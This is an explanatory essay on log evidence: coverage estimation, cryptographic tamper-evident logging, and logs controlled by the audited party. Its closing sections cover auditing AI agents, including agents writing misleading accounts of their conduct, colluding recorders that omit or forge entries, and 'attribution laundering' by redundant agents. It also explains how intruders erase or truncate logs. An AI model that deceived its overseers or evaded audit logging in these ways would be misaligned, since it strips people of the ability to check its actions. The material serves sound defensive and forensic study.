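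The employer can also estimate how many commands left no entry. If the kernel's log holds 4,600 commands for the month and that is 92% of the total, then about 5,000 were run and about 400 are missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them, and seeing what fraction of a later catch has marks.

The calculation assumes that the two records fail independently, so that an event missing from the first is no more likely than any other event to be missing from the second. Overload can easily break this assumption if both recorders run on the same server. In the following example, 1,000 events took place, 200 of them while the server was overloaded.

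| | Quiet periods | Overload | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events that took place | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| In the log | 784 | 40 | 824 |
| In the second record | 800 | 20 | 820 |
| In both | 784 | 4 | 788 |

The investigator doesn't know the figures in the top row. Of the 820 events in the second record, 788 are also in the log, so the investigator would estimate that the log covers 96% of events and is missing 33, when it actually covers 82% and is missing 176. The estimate is wrong because both recorders failed during the overload, so the second record has few of the events missing from the log.

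An investigator who knows when the server was overloaded can estimate coverage more accurately by treating quiet and overloaded periods separately. The estimates are then 98% for quiet periods and 20% under overload. Both are correct here, although with only 20 events the second could be anywhere from about 8% to 42%. Choosing a second record from a different machine also helps. The gateway's record is better than sudo's log because sudo runs on files1 and may suffer from the same overload.

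Comparing the main log with a backup can also make the main log look less complete than it is. If the backup recorder starts only when the main one fails, almost nothing in the backup will appear in the main log, so the main log will seem to have missed almost everything even if it missed very little.

The sample must also resemble the event in question. Gateway recordings contain the commands people type but not what scripts do, so 92% coverage of typed commands is a poor guide to whether the kernel's log would have recorded a deletion by cleanup.sh.

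With those conditions met, the employer can work out how much a missing entry should count. Suppose it suspects that rkhan typed a certain command on files1, but the kernel's log has no entry for it. With 92% coverage, there is an 8% chance of finding no entry if she typed the command, and a 100% chance if she didn't. The missing entry therefore divides the odds that she typed it by 12.5. If the employer had thought it 50% likely that she typed the command, the probability falls to about 7%. If other evidence had already made it 90% likely, the probability falls only to about 42%, and the employer should keep investigating.

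A missing entry is much weaker evidence that a command was not typed if the suspect could have removed the entry. rkhan had root access on files1. If there is a 50% chance that she would have deleted the entry after typing the command, the chance of finding no entry when she had typed it rises from 8% to 54%. Finding no entry would then lower a 50% probability that she typed the command only to 35%. A sample of routine commands would not reveal the risk of deletion, because nobody had a reason to delete those entries.

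## Integrity: detecting entries changed after they were written

Sequence numbers reveal entries that a logger lost by accident. They do little against rkhan, who had root access on files1 and could have deleted an entry and renumbered the rest, or changed a file name in an entry. Cryptography can make such changes detectable, usually by attaching a short value to the log that is computed from its entries. The protection depends on who can compute that value, and when.

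### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same output, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. SHA-256, a common choice, outputs 256 bits. A hash stored beside an entry guards only against accidental changes, because computing a hash requires no secret and someone who edits the entry can replace the hash too.

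A message authentication code (MAC) computes a tag from the message and a secret key. Someone who edits an entry without the key can only guess the new tag, and the chance of guessing a 64-bit tag is about one in 18 quintillion. The check value in Ellison and Schneier's example was a MAC, and a log protected by a MAC has the same weakness, because anyone who can check a tag can also create one.

Digital signatures don't have this weakness, but signing an entry takes far more computation than generating a MAC, which matters for a logger that has to protect thousands of entries a second.

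### A hash chain on five entries

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the previous hash. A toy version shows how this works. Let the entries be the numbers 12, 45, 7, 88 and 30, and let each chain value be

h = (31 × previous value + entry) mod 997,

where "mod 997" means the remainder after dividing by 997, and the chain starts from 0. The second value is 31 × 12 + 45 = 417. The third is 31 × 417 + 7 = 12,934, which leaves a remainder of 970.

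| Original entry | Original chain | Chain after changing 45 to 40 | Chain after also changing 7 to 162 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 45 | 417 | 412 | 412 |
| 7 | 970 | 815 | 970 |
| 88 | 248 | 428 | 248 |
| 30 | 739 | 337 | 739 |

If someone changes 45 to 40 but leaves the stored chain unchanged, the log fails the first check because the second value should now be 412. A more careful forger recomputes all the later values. The log is then consistent and ends in 337, so the change can't be detected from the log alone.

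The change can be detected only if someone has kept the number 739 where the forger cannot alter it. Storing such a value elsewhere, for instance with an auditor or in a newspaper, is called anchoring. One number is enough for the whole log because it depends on all five entries.

The last column shows why the toy formula would be useless in practice. Lowering the second entry by 5 lowers the next product by 31 × 5 = 155, so raising the third entry by 155 cancels the change. The chain still ends in 739, so the anchor doesn't reveal the change. SHA-256 has no known shortcut like this, so a forger would have to try inputs more or less at random.

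An anchor covers only the entries that came before it. If files1 submits an anchor every hour, an intruder can still rewrite up to an hour of entries without contradicting any anchor.

### Keys that the machine erases

A MAC doesn't protect the entries since the last anchor from an intruder who takes over the machine. The machine needs the key to compute the tags, so the intruder gets the key too and can write valid tags for a false history.

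In 1997, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed a way to stop an intruder who steals a machine's key from forging earlier log entries, a property they called forward integrity. The machine regularly uses a one-way function to derive a new key from the old one, then erases the old one. An intruder finds only the current key, which can't be used to forge earlier tags. According to *Faster Yet Safer* (Hoang, Wu and Yuan, 2022), the key in Bellare and Yee's design changed at set times, so an intruder who arrived partway through an interval could forge every entry since the interval began. Later designs use a new key for every entry.

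Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, combined changing keys with a hash chain. Before logging starts, the machine and a trusted computer agree on a secret, A₀. For each entry i, the machine then does the following, in slightly simplified form:

1. It encrypts the entry with a key derived from Aᵢ and the type of entry.
2. It computes the chain value Yᵢ = hash(Yᵢ₋₁, encrypted entry, type).
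3. It computes the tag Zᵢ = MAC(Yᵢ) under the key Aᵢ, and stores the encrypted entry, its type, Yᵢ and Zᵢ.
4. It computes Aᵢ₊₁ = hash(Aᵢ) and erases Aᵢ.

An intruder who arrives after entry 100 finds A₁₀₁ and can't compute A₁₀₀ from it. The trusted computer still has A₀, so it can compute every key and check every tag. An intruder who arrives between steps 3 and 4 of entry 100 gets A₁₀₀, so that one entry is unprotected.

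The chain is computed from the encrypted entries, so an outside reviewer can follow it without reading them. The trusted computer can give the reviewer decryption keys for only certain types of entry, and those keys don't let the reviewer change anything. For example, a hospital could let a contractor check that a log is intact without revealing patients' names.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that once an intruder takes over the machine, it will log whatever the intruder wants, and no cryptography can prevent this. Cryptography also can't stop an intruder from deleting the log, so preventing deletion takes something like a write-once disk or a printer. (They mention that Clifford Stoll, who tracked an intruder through a laboratory's computers in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked machine for this purpose.) A deletion also goes unnoticed until the machine next contacts the trusted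 computer. The scheme is for machines without a fast, reliable and permanent link to the trusted computer, since a machine with such a link could send each entry there as it was written. Administrators can choose how often to connect according to how often they expect intrusions.

When a log is protected with a MAC, whoever holds the initial secret, A₀, can check the log but can also forge all of it from the first entry. If Fujitsu had kept such a log of its privileged sessions and the Post Office had held A₀, a subpostmaster's lawyer would have had to take the Post Office's word that nobody had rewritten it. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public keys so that a defendant's expert could verify a log without being able to forge one. Anchoring also helps if the holder of A₀ lodged a value with a third party before the dispute began.

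### Truncated logs and convenient crashes

In a truncation attack, an intruder deletes the most recent log entries along with their tags. If the last five of 100 entries are deleted, the remaining 95 still pass verification. The attack doesn't work for long on a machine that keeps logging, because the next entry would need a tag under key 96 and the machine now holds only key 101. But if the log appears to have stopped after entry 95, an auditor who checks it that day has no reason to suspect a deletion.

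In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the machine finishes a log by writing a closing record and then erasing its last key. Nobody can later forge a valid closing record at an earlier point, so nobody can remove entries from the end of a finished log undetected. A log still in use has no closing record, but an administrator can ask the machine to log a known message just before each audit and check that it appears with a valid tag.

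Another remedy is to keep a single tag instead of separate ones. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li, 2019) describes a scheme in which each new tag covers both the new entry and the previous tag, which the machine then deletes. To drop the last five of 100 entries, the intruder would need the tag made after entry 95, which the machine has already deleted.

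Crashes make tampering harder to detect because they also damage logs that nobody has altered. A computer holds recent writes in temporary memory, so a crash can erase the latest entries or leave a log whose tag doesn't match its contents. An auditor therefore has to accept some damage after a crash. In 2017, Erik-Oliver Blass and Guevara Noubir pointed out that an intruder can exploit this by altering the log and then crashing the machine. They found that every existing secure logging scheme was vulnerable.

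The number of discrepancies an auditor must tolerate depends on the size of the temporary memory. If it holds up to 100 entries, Avizheh and colleagues calculate that 200 positions in the log are in doubt, 100 on each side of the last entry found on the disk. The record of a break-in can easily fit in 100 entries.

Blass and Noubir's system, SLiC, encrypts the entries and stores them in a scrambled order, so that an intruder who sees the file once can't tell which ones to remove. However, the owner has to unscramble the whole file to search it. Avizheh and colleagues show that SLiC fails against an insider who watches the file as it grows, because the insider can locate each new entry by comparing the file before and after it is added.

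They prove that no scheme can stop such an insider if the auditor has only the initial secret. Their scheme needs a small protected memory that the insider cannot access until the takeover. This memory holds two keys, one that changes with every entry and one that changes at random intervals. A crash could plausibly spoil a key as it changes, but it would seldom spoil both, and the surviving key limits how far back the insider can rewind the log. The entries stay readable, and the scheme ran much faster than SLiC on both a desktop and a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. It lowers but does not eliminate the insider's chance of success, so an unexplained crash soon after a privileged login is still worth investigating, whatever the result of checking the tags.

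### Merkle trees and public anchors

An auditor who holds only the last value of a hash chain must work through a long stretch of the chain to confirm that it contains a given entry. A Merkle tree greatly reduces this work by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until one value remains. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, which documents software for such logs, calls this value the tree head hash.

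With the toy formula, the first two entries, 12 and 45, give 417, and the next two, 7 and 88, give 31 × 7 + 88 = 305. Combining those results gives 31 × 417 + 305 = 13,232, which leaves a remainder of 271. Suppose an auditor holds 271 and wants proof that 45 is the second entry. The logger sends 12 and 305. The auditor computes 417 from 12 and 45, then 271 from 417 and 305, without seeing 7 or 88. Doubling the number of entries adds one value to the proof.

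Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, tested a tamper-evident log on 80 million entries from real system logs. Their program could prove that a given entry was present with 3 kilobytes of data, whereas a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes.

An auditor can also use their tree to check that a log has only grown. Suppose the auditor recorded the head when the log had three entries and again when it had seven. The logger sends five hashes: one for entries 1 and 2 together, one each for entries 3 and 4, one for 5 and 6 together, and one for 7. The auditor combines all five, which should give the newer head, then treats entries 4 to 7 as empty and combines the rest, which should give the older one. If both match, the first three entries haven't changed.

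These proofs protect against a logger that is dishonest from the start, whereas forward integrity assumes that the machine was honest until it was taken over. The proofs require constant checking, because a dishonest logger can leave out a new entry if it can predict that nobody will audit it. Crosby and Wallach therefore require each client that submits an entry to pass the new head to auditors at once, and they assume that at least one auditor cannot be corrupted.

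A dishonest logger could also keep two versions of the log and show a different one to each auditor. Every proof would pass within its own version. To catch this, auditors have to compare the heads they have received, or the logger has to publish each head where everyone sees the same one. Schneier and Kelsey had already suggested a similar check, in which machines that don't trust one another regularly write each other's current chain values into their own logs. An intruder rewriting last month's entries on one machine would then have to alter the other machines' logs too.

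The public logs that record website certificates use Merkle trees of this kind. Rebuilding and publishing the tree takes time, so a log at first gives each submitter only a signed promise to include the certificate within a stated maximum delay.

A Merkle tree can also let the logger delete expired entries and prove that it kept the rest, if each part of the tree carries a summary of its contents, such as the latest date on which any of its entries will be needed. This would help a company whose retention rules require it to delete old logs, because an investigator could distinguish routine deletion from a cover-up.

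Crosby and Wallach's program handled 1,750 entries a second on one processor core, or 10,500 if other hardware computed the signatures. A busy server's system-call log can easily exceed that, so this design suits a central log server better than the kernel of each machine.

### The interval before protection

All these methods protect an entry from the moment the logger tags or hashes it. Until 2020, designers had assumed that this happened at effectively the same time as the event. In *Logging to the Danger Zone*, Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues (2020) measured the delay on Linux and found that an entry waits in the kernel's buffer for 25 to 250 milliseconds before it reaches the program that protects it.

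Log entries can wait in a memory buffer for a quarter of a second before the logger protects them. If an attack gives an intruder root access within that time, the intruder controls the buffer and can remove or change the evidence of the break-in. The logger then protects whatever remains. Sending logs to another machine doesn't solve this, because the entries pass through the same buffer first. According to Hoang and colleagues, the delay also grows with the load on the machine, so an intruder can lengthen it by setting off a burst of activity.

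Paccagnella and colleagues responded with KennyLoggings, which computes a tag inside the kernel as soon as the entry exists, before it joins the queue. This approach, which they call synchronous integrity, adds about 340 nanoseconds to each event. *Logging to the Danger Zone* reports a total slowdown of 8% to 11% on programs that generate many log entries. Simple operations slow down more when many threads (parallel strands of a program) run at once, because the threads have to take turns using the current key. Reading a single byte took between 20% and 48% longer, depending on the number of threads.

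KennyLoggings saves time by computing 200,000 keys in advance and keeping them in the kernel's memory, where they take up 3.2 megabytes. Hoang and colleagues think this exposes the keys to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing. They also found a mistake in the security argument. KennyLoggings uses one value both as the key for the current entry and as the source of the next key, which invalidates the proof taken from Bellare and Yee. A different proof seems possible, but it needs a stronger assumption about the hash function.

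The proposed replacement, QuickLog2, keeps a single tag for the whole log and only 48 bytes of sensitive material. It tags a 256-byte entry in 205 nanoseconds, compared with 362 for KennyLoggings. It also uses AES, a NIST-approved cipher. US agencies must use approved algorithms, so they cannot use KennyLoggings.

### Nitro

Because QuickLog2 uses a single tag, a failed check doesn't show where the log was altered, so one changed byte puts the whole log in doubt. Nitro, which Zhao and colleagues built, also keeps a running tag but saves an encrypted copy of it from time to time.

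Nitro combines the entries' tags into one running tag with XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ. Suppose three entries have the four-bit tags 1011, 0110 and 0011. After the second entry the running tag is 1011 XOR 0110 = 1101, and after the third it is 1110. XOR gives the same result in any order, so if two entries shared a key, swapping them could go unnoticed. Nitro uses a new key for each entry, so a swap changes the running tag.

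If Nitro saved 1101 in plain form, an intruder could delete the third entry and put 1101 back as the current tag, and the shortened log would pass verification. So Nitro combines 1101 with a secret mask, say 0101, and saves the result, 1000. The keys and masks come from a secret state that Nitro replaces after each entry, so the state that produced 0101 is gone by the time an intruder gets in.

An auditor who knows the starting state can recreate every mask. Suppose Nitro saved a copy after every 1,000 entries, and the copy at 7,000 matches but the one at 8,000 doesn't. The first 7,000 entries are then intact and usable, at least those written before the takeover. The check is of little use if the intruder has wiped the disk, so Zhao and colleagues suggest combining Nitro with storage that nobody can rewrite.

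Each processor core keeps its own key, state and tag, so the cores don't have to wait for one another. On the 36-core test machine, the secrets took up about 1.2 kilobytes in total. Nitro runs on eBPF, so administrators don't have to rebuild the kernel, as they do for KennyLoggings and QuickLog2. AES is slow in eBPF, so Nitro uses a MAC called Chaskey. Chaskey is an ISO standard, but that alone wouldn't satisfy the rule on NIST-approved algorithms.

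| Logger | Tags kept | Secrets in memory | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KennyLoggings | One per entry, about 5% more storage | 3.2 megabytes | 8% to 11% slower on log-heavy programs |
| QuickLog2 | One for the whole log | 48 bytes | 15.9% to 895.1% more processor time in Zhao and colleagues' tests |
| Nitro | One per core, plus occasional encrypted copies | About 1.2 kilobytes on 36 cores | 10 to 25 times less overhead than earlier loggers under stress, 2 to 10 times less on ordinary programs |

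The figures for KennyLoggings and QuickLog2 aren't comparable, so the table doesn't show that KennyLoggings has lower overhead. QuickLog2 was faster when its designers ran both on the same machine. The much larger figures come from workloads that Zhao and colleagues chose to push loggers to their limits, and QuickLog2 often crashed the machine during one of them. Zhao and colleagues designed Nitro and ran these tests themselves, though they took the workloads from other researchers' papers and published their code.

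The gains from Nitro-R, which drops repeated entries before tagging them, are less clear. The paper's introduction gives an average reduction in overhead of 34%, but its results section gives 24% for stress tests and 11% for ordinary programs.

### The forward-authenticity game

Cryptographers define security with a game between an attacker and a referee. Zhao and colleagues call theirs forward authenticity. With slightly different letters, it goes like this:

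1. The attacker chooses the log entries M₁, …, Mₙ.
2. The referee picks a random starting state S₀ and key K₀, keeps them secret, and runs the logger on the entries. This produces the final tag T and the encrypted copies X₁, …, Xₙ of the running tag after each entry.
3. The attacker receives T, all the encrypted copies, and the current state Sₙ and key Kₙ.
4. The attacker submits a log M′₁, …, M′ₘ and a tag T′.
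5. The referee starts again from S₀ and K₀ and computes T*, the tag that the submitted log ought to have.

The attacker wins if both of these hold:

- m < n, or (M′₁, …, M′ₙ) ≠ (M₁, …, Mₙ)
- T* = T′

The first condition means that the attacker has changed, removed or reordered entries written before the takeover, and the second means that the auditor's check still passes. Adding entries after Mₙ doesn't count as a win, since anyone with the current key can do that.

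The rules favour the attacker. A real intruder doesn't choose the earlier entries and finds only the few encrypted copies that Nitro saved. If the attacker almost never wins under these rules, a real intruder should do no better.

An attacker can always win the game against KennyLoggings because it stores its tags unencrypted, so the attacker can submit the first n − 1 entries with their matching tag. Hoang and colleagues consider this truncation less serious, because the log can't continue properly afterwards and a later audit will detect it. Both assessments are right, but the game covers only a single audit. An investigator who copies a disk once, the day after a break-in, may not have a later audit to rely on.

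For Nitro, Zhao and colleagues prove that an attacker's chance of winning is at most

a + b + 1/2⁶⁴.

Here 1/2⁶⁴ is the chance of guessing a 64-bit tag. The terms a and b measure how well anyone with similar computing time could distinguish the outputs of the key-derivation and tagging functions from random strings. Nitro uses Chaskey for both functions. With 36 cores the bound is 36 times larger, but the guessing term is still about one in 500 quadrillion.

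They also staged two known attacks 20 times each, with the logger saving a tag for every entry. Nitro detected the tampering every time and correctly identified the unaltered entries. Forty successes can't confirm odds like those in the theorem, but they're some evidence that the program does what the mathematics describes.

### What the theorem assumes and what it promises

The proof shows that tampering with Nitro's log is at least as hard as breaking Chaskey. Nobody has proved that Chaskey, or any other practical MAC, is hard to break. Cryptographers trust these functions because years of attempts to break them have failed.

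The other assumptions concern the machine and the people around it:

- The auditor received the starting state safely and has kept it secret.
- Nobody can recover a key or state after the logger overwrites it.
- The intruder couldn't read secrets in the kernel's memory before gaining root access.
- The kernel tagged the entries about the break-in before the intruder gained that access.
- The log reaches a trusted machine, where somebody runs the check.

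Paccagnella and colleagues showed that the fourth assumption was false for earlier loggers. Tagging entries in the kernel makes it much more plausible, but the theorem can't prove it because the game starts with entries that already have tags.

If all the assumptions hold, an auditor will almost certainly notice any change to entries written before the takeover. The theorem guarantees only detection, not prevention of the change or recovery of the original. It doesn't cover events that the logger dropped before tagging, and it applies equally to entries that were false when written.

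On files1, the theorem would cover the entries for rkhan's login and for the `sudo -s` command that made her root. As root, she could have read the current key at any time. If she didn't read it until after the script ran, the entry for the deletion of orders.db has the same protection as the entry for her login. But an auditor can't tell from the tags when she first read the key, so they can rely on the theorem only up to the moment she became root, which was before the deletion.

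## Truth: entries written by the system under audit

Suppose files1 runs Nitro, and rkhan, after becoming root, makes the logger falsely record that she copied orders.db to a backup disk before running the script. The logger tags the false entry like any other, so every tag is valid when an auditor checks the log. When her employer accuses her of destroying the data, she cites the entry as evidence that she backed it up.

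The entry deserves little weight, and the argument for discounting it applies to a great many logs:

1. Whoever controls the writer of a log can make it record anything.
2. The audited party controls the writer.
3. Nothing outside that party's control checks the entries.
4. So the entries are weak evidence in that party's favour.

rkhan's control of the writer casts doubt on entries in her favour, such as one recording a backup, because she had a reason to invent them. It casts very little doubt on an entry showing that she deleted the file, which she had no reason to invent.

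### How much weight an entry loses

Suppose, using invented figures, that an honest writer records a backup with probability 0.99 if it happened and 0.01 if it didn't, perhaps because a program reports success too early. The entry is then 99 times as likely if the backup happened as if it didn't. An investigator multiplies the prior odds by this number, called the likelihood ratio.

Now add a 10% chance that rkhan controlled the writer and would have made the entry whether or not she had copied the file. The probabilities of finding the entry become:

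- If the backup happened: 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.991
- If it didn't: 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109

The ratio falls from 99 to about 9. The table repeats the calculation for other chances of control, starting from a 50% belief that the backup happened.

| Chance that the writer is controlled and would make the entry anyway | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the backup after seeing the entry |
|---|---|---|
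| 0% | 99 | 99% |
| 1% | 50 | 98% |
| 10% | 9 | 90% |
| 50% | 2 | 66% |

A more accurate logger barely raises the ratio. With a 10% chance of control, eliminating all of the honest writer's mistakes would raise it only from 9 to 10. The ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the chance of control, so past a certain point an investigator learns more by asking who could have written the entry than by testing the software.

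An entry against rkhan's interest, such as the one for the deletion, keeps its full weight as evidence despite the same 10%. If she controlled the writer, she would have kept the entry out of the log whether or not the deletion happened. The probability of finding the entry is therefore 0.9 × 0.99 if the deletion happened and 0.9 × 0.01 if it didn't, and the ratio is still 99. This holds only if rkhan is the person who might control the writer. A colleague with root access and a grudge could have invented the deletion, because the entry would serve the colleague's interest.

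Little data exists for estimating the chance of control. *CUSTOS* (Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a tamper-evident logger, cites reports that 72% of incident response specialists had encountered tampered logs. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022), which describes a rival design, gives 72% as the share of investigations in which analysts found tampering. The second claim is much stronger, because a specialist who found one altered log in fifty cases would count toward the first figure. The two numbers probably come from the same survey, in which case at least one paper misreports it. Neither figure separates invented entries from deleted or altered ones, and an investigator weighing rkhan's backup entry would need the rate for invented ones.

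### Isolating part of the writer

Several designs attack the first premise by putting part of the writer where even root can't interfere with it. Custos uses an enclave, a region of memory that the processor closes to all other software, including the operating system. It works like this:

1. For each new entry, the enclave updates a running hash of the current block of entries.
2. When another machine demands an audit, the enclave finishes the hash, signs it with a key that only the enclave can read, and starts a new block.
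3. The audited machine sends the entries and signatures to the auditing machine, which checks them and keeps a copy.

An intruder who deletes a logged entry can't get a matching signature for the shortened block, so the deletion can be detected. Killing the logger before it signs doesn't hide the deletion either, because when the enclave restarts, it compares its saved block number with a hardware counter and raises an error if they differ.

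A single log server would be an obvious target, so in Custos the machines audit one another at random. Suppose an intruder controls one machine and 50 of the 100 others, and Custos requires copies of each block on four machines. In the simplest case, the chance that all four copies go to controlled machines, where the intruder can delete them, is

50/100 × 49/99 × 48/98 × 47/97 ≈ 5.9%.

With ten copies it is about 0.06%. On demanding workloads, Custos added 2% to 7% to the running time of ordinary logging, and its audits added 3% to network traffic.

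Custos hashes log entries only after they have waited in the kernel's buffer, so an intruder with root access can remove the record of a break-in before Custos hashes it.

HardLog narrows this gap with a separate device attached to the machine. The prototype was a small single-board computer connected by USB. The device accepts new entries but changes or deletes old ones only if a remote administrator sends the command over an encrypted connection.

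Ideally the machine would send every entry to the device before letting the event go ahead, but Ahmad and colleagues show that this is too slow. Over the fastest connection they tested, storing one 512-byte entry took 19.4 microseconds, which allows a little over 50,000 entries a second, while a busy machine can produce hundreds of thousands. HardLog therefore makes a program wait only at critical events, such as starting another program or changing permissions, which attackers usually need to take over. Entries for other events, such as reading a file, reach the device within 15 milliseconds. HardLog slowed a range of programs by 6.3% on average compared with no auditing.

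Ahmad and colleagues considered a 15-millisecond gap before an entry is protected safe because the best attack known at the time needed hundreds of milliseconds. In later tests by other researchers, a simple attack tampered with a log in about 5 milliseconds. OmniLog, a newer system, is designed to leave no gap. Zhao and colleagues group it with HardLog and object that such systems need special hardware, and that waiting for each entry to reach protected storage slows a busy machine considerably. HardLog avoids most of that slowdown by allowing the gap.

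With HardLog on files1, the device would store the entry for `sudo -s` before rkhan had a root shell, and the entry for starting cleanup.sh before the script ran. She couldn't remove either entry, but the device would also permanently store her false backup entry.

These systems isolate the storage or signing of entries, but the operating system still observes the events. Custos's enclave hashes whatever the logging program passes to it, and HardLog's device stores whatever the kernel sends. Both papers assume that the machine logs accurately until someone takes it over, and Ahmad and colleagues state that "post-compromise logs have no value". So a narrower version of the first premise still holds. Whoever takes over the machine can make the log record anything from then on, but can't rewrite existing entries.

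Even the earlier entries require trust in somebody. Custos requires trust in the processor's maker and in an administrator who runs the service holding the machines' public keys and answers the alarms. HardLog requires trust in whoever built the device and in the remote administrator, who can delete entries by design. This is sensible for a company defending itself against intruders, but it doesn't help an outsider who suspects the company, because the company employs the administrator.

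### Giving the writer to someone else

An organisation can make the second premise false by having someone other than the audited party write the log. A gateway does this by making its own record of what passes through it. A log collector stores entries from files1 on a machine that rkhan can't reach, but files1 still writes them.

Even a gateway's recording is direct evidence only of what the gateway observed. If cleanup.sh had printed "backup complete" without making a backup, the recording would accurately show a false message. The recording is independent evidence of what rkhan typed and what appeared on her screen, but as evidence about the disk it is only as reliable as the programs on files1.

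The second premise can also be false for part of a log, because an intruder controls the writer only from the takeover onwards, and forward integrity can protect the earlier entries. To rely on those entries, an investigator has to date the takeover, often from the same log. This can fail because many of 164 published kernel exploit demonstrations leave no entry under commonly used audit rules.

When the audited party owned the system from the start, as Fujitsu did with Horizon, there was no takeover and so no earlier period when the log was safe from that party. Which party's control matters also depends on the dispute. In a case against rkhan, the gateway's recording is independent evidence because she doesn't control the gateway. If she claims that the employer faked the recording to get rid of her, the relevant party is the employer, which controls the writer, and her lawyer should want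 the cloud provider's log.

### A vote count with an erasable log

Counties used GEMS, software made by Diebold's election subsidiary, to tally ballots. In the November 2008 election, version 1.18.19 dropped 197 ballots from the count in Humboldt County, California. In 2009 the California Secretary of State reported that some of the program's audit logs had a "Clear" button that let the operator erase them, and that the logs did not record an operator's deletion of a batch of ballots.

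The first two premises held. The people counting the votes ran the program that recorded how they counted them, and they could erase the record with a click. The Humboldt ballots disappeared through a software fault, but an official who deleted them on purpose could have left the same log. If a losing candidate had accused the county of deleting ballots, a log showing no deletions would therefore have been worthless as a defence.

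The company, by then called Premier, had already removed the button. A manager named Bales testified at the state's hearing that a version released two weeks after 1.18.19 had no Clear button, according to VotersUnite's *Elections company could face more problems (CA)*, a copy of a local news report. But Bales also testified that none of the later versions recorded an operator's deletion of ballots. Removing the button protected existing entries, but the entries for deleted ballots mattered more, and the program still didn't write them. Bales said that the company hadn't intended the omission, and that the feature wasn't in the original program.

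The third premise was false in Humboldt County, because the paper ballots still existed. A volunteer project working with the county scanned them on separate equipment and got a count that didn't match the official one. GEMS had no part in making the paper record and couldn't change it.

### Checking entries against outside records

The value of a second record depends heavily on who controls it. In the earlier illustration, there was a 10% chance that the writer was controlled. Suppose now that two logs contain the backup entry and that their accidental errors are independent.

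If different parties might control the two logs, and one's doing so makes the other's no more likely, the likelihood ratios multiply, and the combined ratio is about 9.1 × 9.1 = 83. If one party controls both or neither, the entries have these probabilities:

- If the backup happened: 0.9 × 0.99² + 0.1 ≈ 0.982
- If it didn't: 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 ≈ 0.100

A second log under the same control then raises the ratio from 9.1 to 9.8, and a hundred more such logs could not raise it above 10.

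*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to audits of AI agents. In its example, an agent matches a company's purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts and flags exceptions. In the first arrangement, the agent writes a monthly report on its own exceptions, and nothing ties the report to what happened. In the second, the company's internal auditors have another agent repeat the matching, but this second agent uses the same family of models, the same software connections and the provider's logs. The paper grades this arrangement as no better than the first, despite the audit team's involvement. In the best arrangement, an outside firm repeats the work with another vendor's model and a fixed set of rules, while the original agent's tool calls are signed and recorded in a log that others witness.

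The zero grade seems slightly too harsh, because a second agent could still catch an arithmetic slip even if it couldn't detect a false log. But the grade is right for dishonest records, since every input to the second audit comes from the same source as the first audit's inputs. The paper analyses the case and doesn't report an experiment.

Most events, such as the deletion of orders.db, leave no outside record. The employer can arrange for one only in advance, for instance by having another company take nightly snapshots of the disk, and then it has to trust that company.

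### When the suspects produce the record

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to design around the argument. It proposes an architecture for investigating harm done by groups of AI agents that belong to several organisations, and it assumes that "the record is produced by the suspects". An agent that expects an investigation may write misleading explanations of its own conduct. A colluding recorder, the paper's term for someone who controls part of the logging system, may omit, reorder or invent entries.

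HANSARD places recorders, called witnesses, at five points that an agent must pass through to act: calls to the model, tool calls, messages to other agents, writes to shared memory, and delegations of work. Each witness adds sequence numbers and a hash chain to its entries and continuously publishes short summaries of its log. The record includes an agent's account of its own reasoning as something to be explained, and investigators may not use it as evidence of a cause.

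None of this stops a colluding recorder, as Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge. They hold that nobody can defeat such a recorder within one trust domain, meaning the systems under one party's control. A design can at most make the false record conflict with records in another domain.

For example, suppose company A's agent asks company B's service to make a payment, and A's recorder omits the request. B's witness logs it as it arrives. Both companies have already published summaries of their logs, so neither can revise its entries to match the other's. Each can keep the contents of its log private until a court demands them. An investigator who compares the two logs will then find the request only in B's.

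The claim seems correct, since a party that controls every record of an event can make the records agree. But an inconsistency shows only that one of the two records is wrong. A may have hidden a request, or B may have invented one, and a third record, such as the bank's, is needed to tell which. Two companies that collude will produce no inconsistency, and an event that only one company could observe leaves no record in a second domain.

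HANSARD limits what investigators may conclude from each grade of evidence. A sealed log with one witness supports a description of what someone recorded. A claim about causes also requires replaying the episode without an agent's action to see whether the harm still occurs. To name the person or organisation responsible, investigators need all of that and agreement between independent witnesses in separate domains. The employer's evidence about orders.db would fail the last requirement, since every record of the deletion comes from its own machines. The standard is demanding, since courts convict people on less, but Sardianos and colleagues are right that relying on a single party's log to identify the culprit leads investigators to confident but wrong conclusions.

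Before the agents start work, the organisation running them must also publish a signed statement of which channels it will record and which it won't. A court could then distinguish evidence that nobody planned to collect from evidence that has gone missing.

Replay has a problem of its own when several agents could each have caused the harm. If agents X and Y both stand ready to send a fraudulent payment, removing X changes nothing because Y sends it, and removing Y changes nothing because X does. Neither seems to be a cause. Sardianos and colleagues call the deliberate use of this trick attribution laundering, and propose a number to detect it:

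ρ = (v(all) − sum of v(each agent)) / v(all),

where v is the effect that removing an agent, or all of them together, has on the probability of harm. For X and Y, removing both prevents the payment, so v(all) = 1, while each agent's own v is 0, and ρ = 1. If instead X had to prepare the payment and Y had to send it, removing either would prevent it, and ρ would be (1 − 2)/1 = −1. A value near 1 means that the group produced the harm although no single member was decisive. Ordinary backup systems have the same structure, because engineers add spare agents so that work continues when one fails, so a high value isn't evidence of bad intent.

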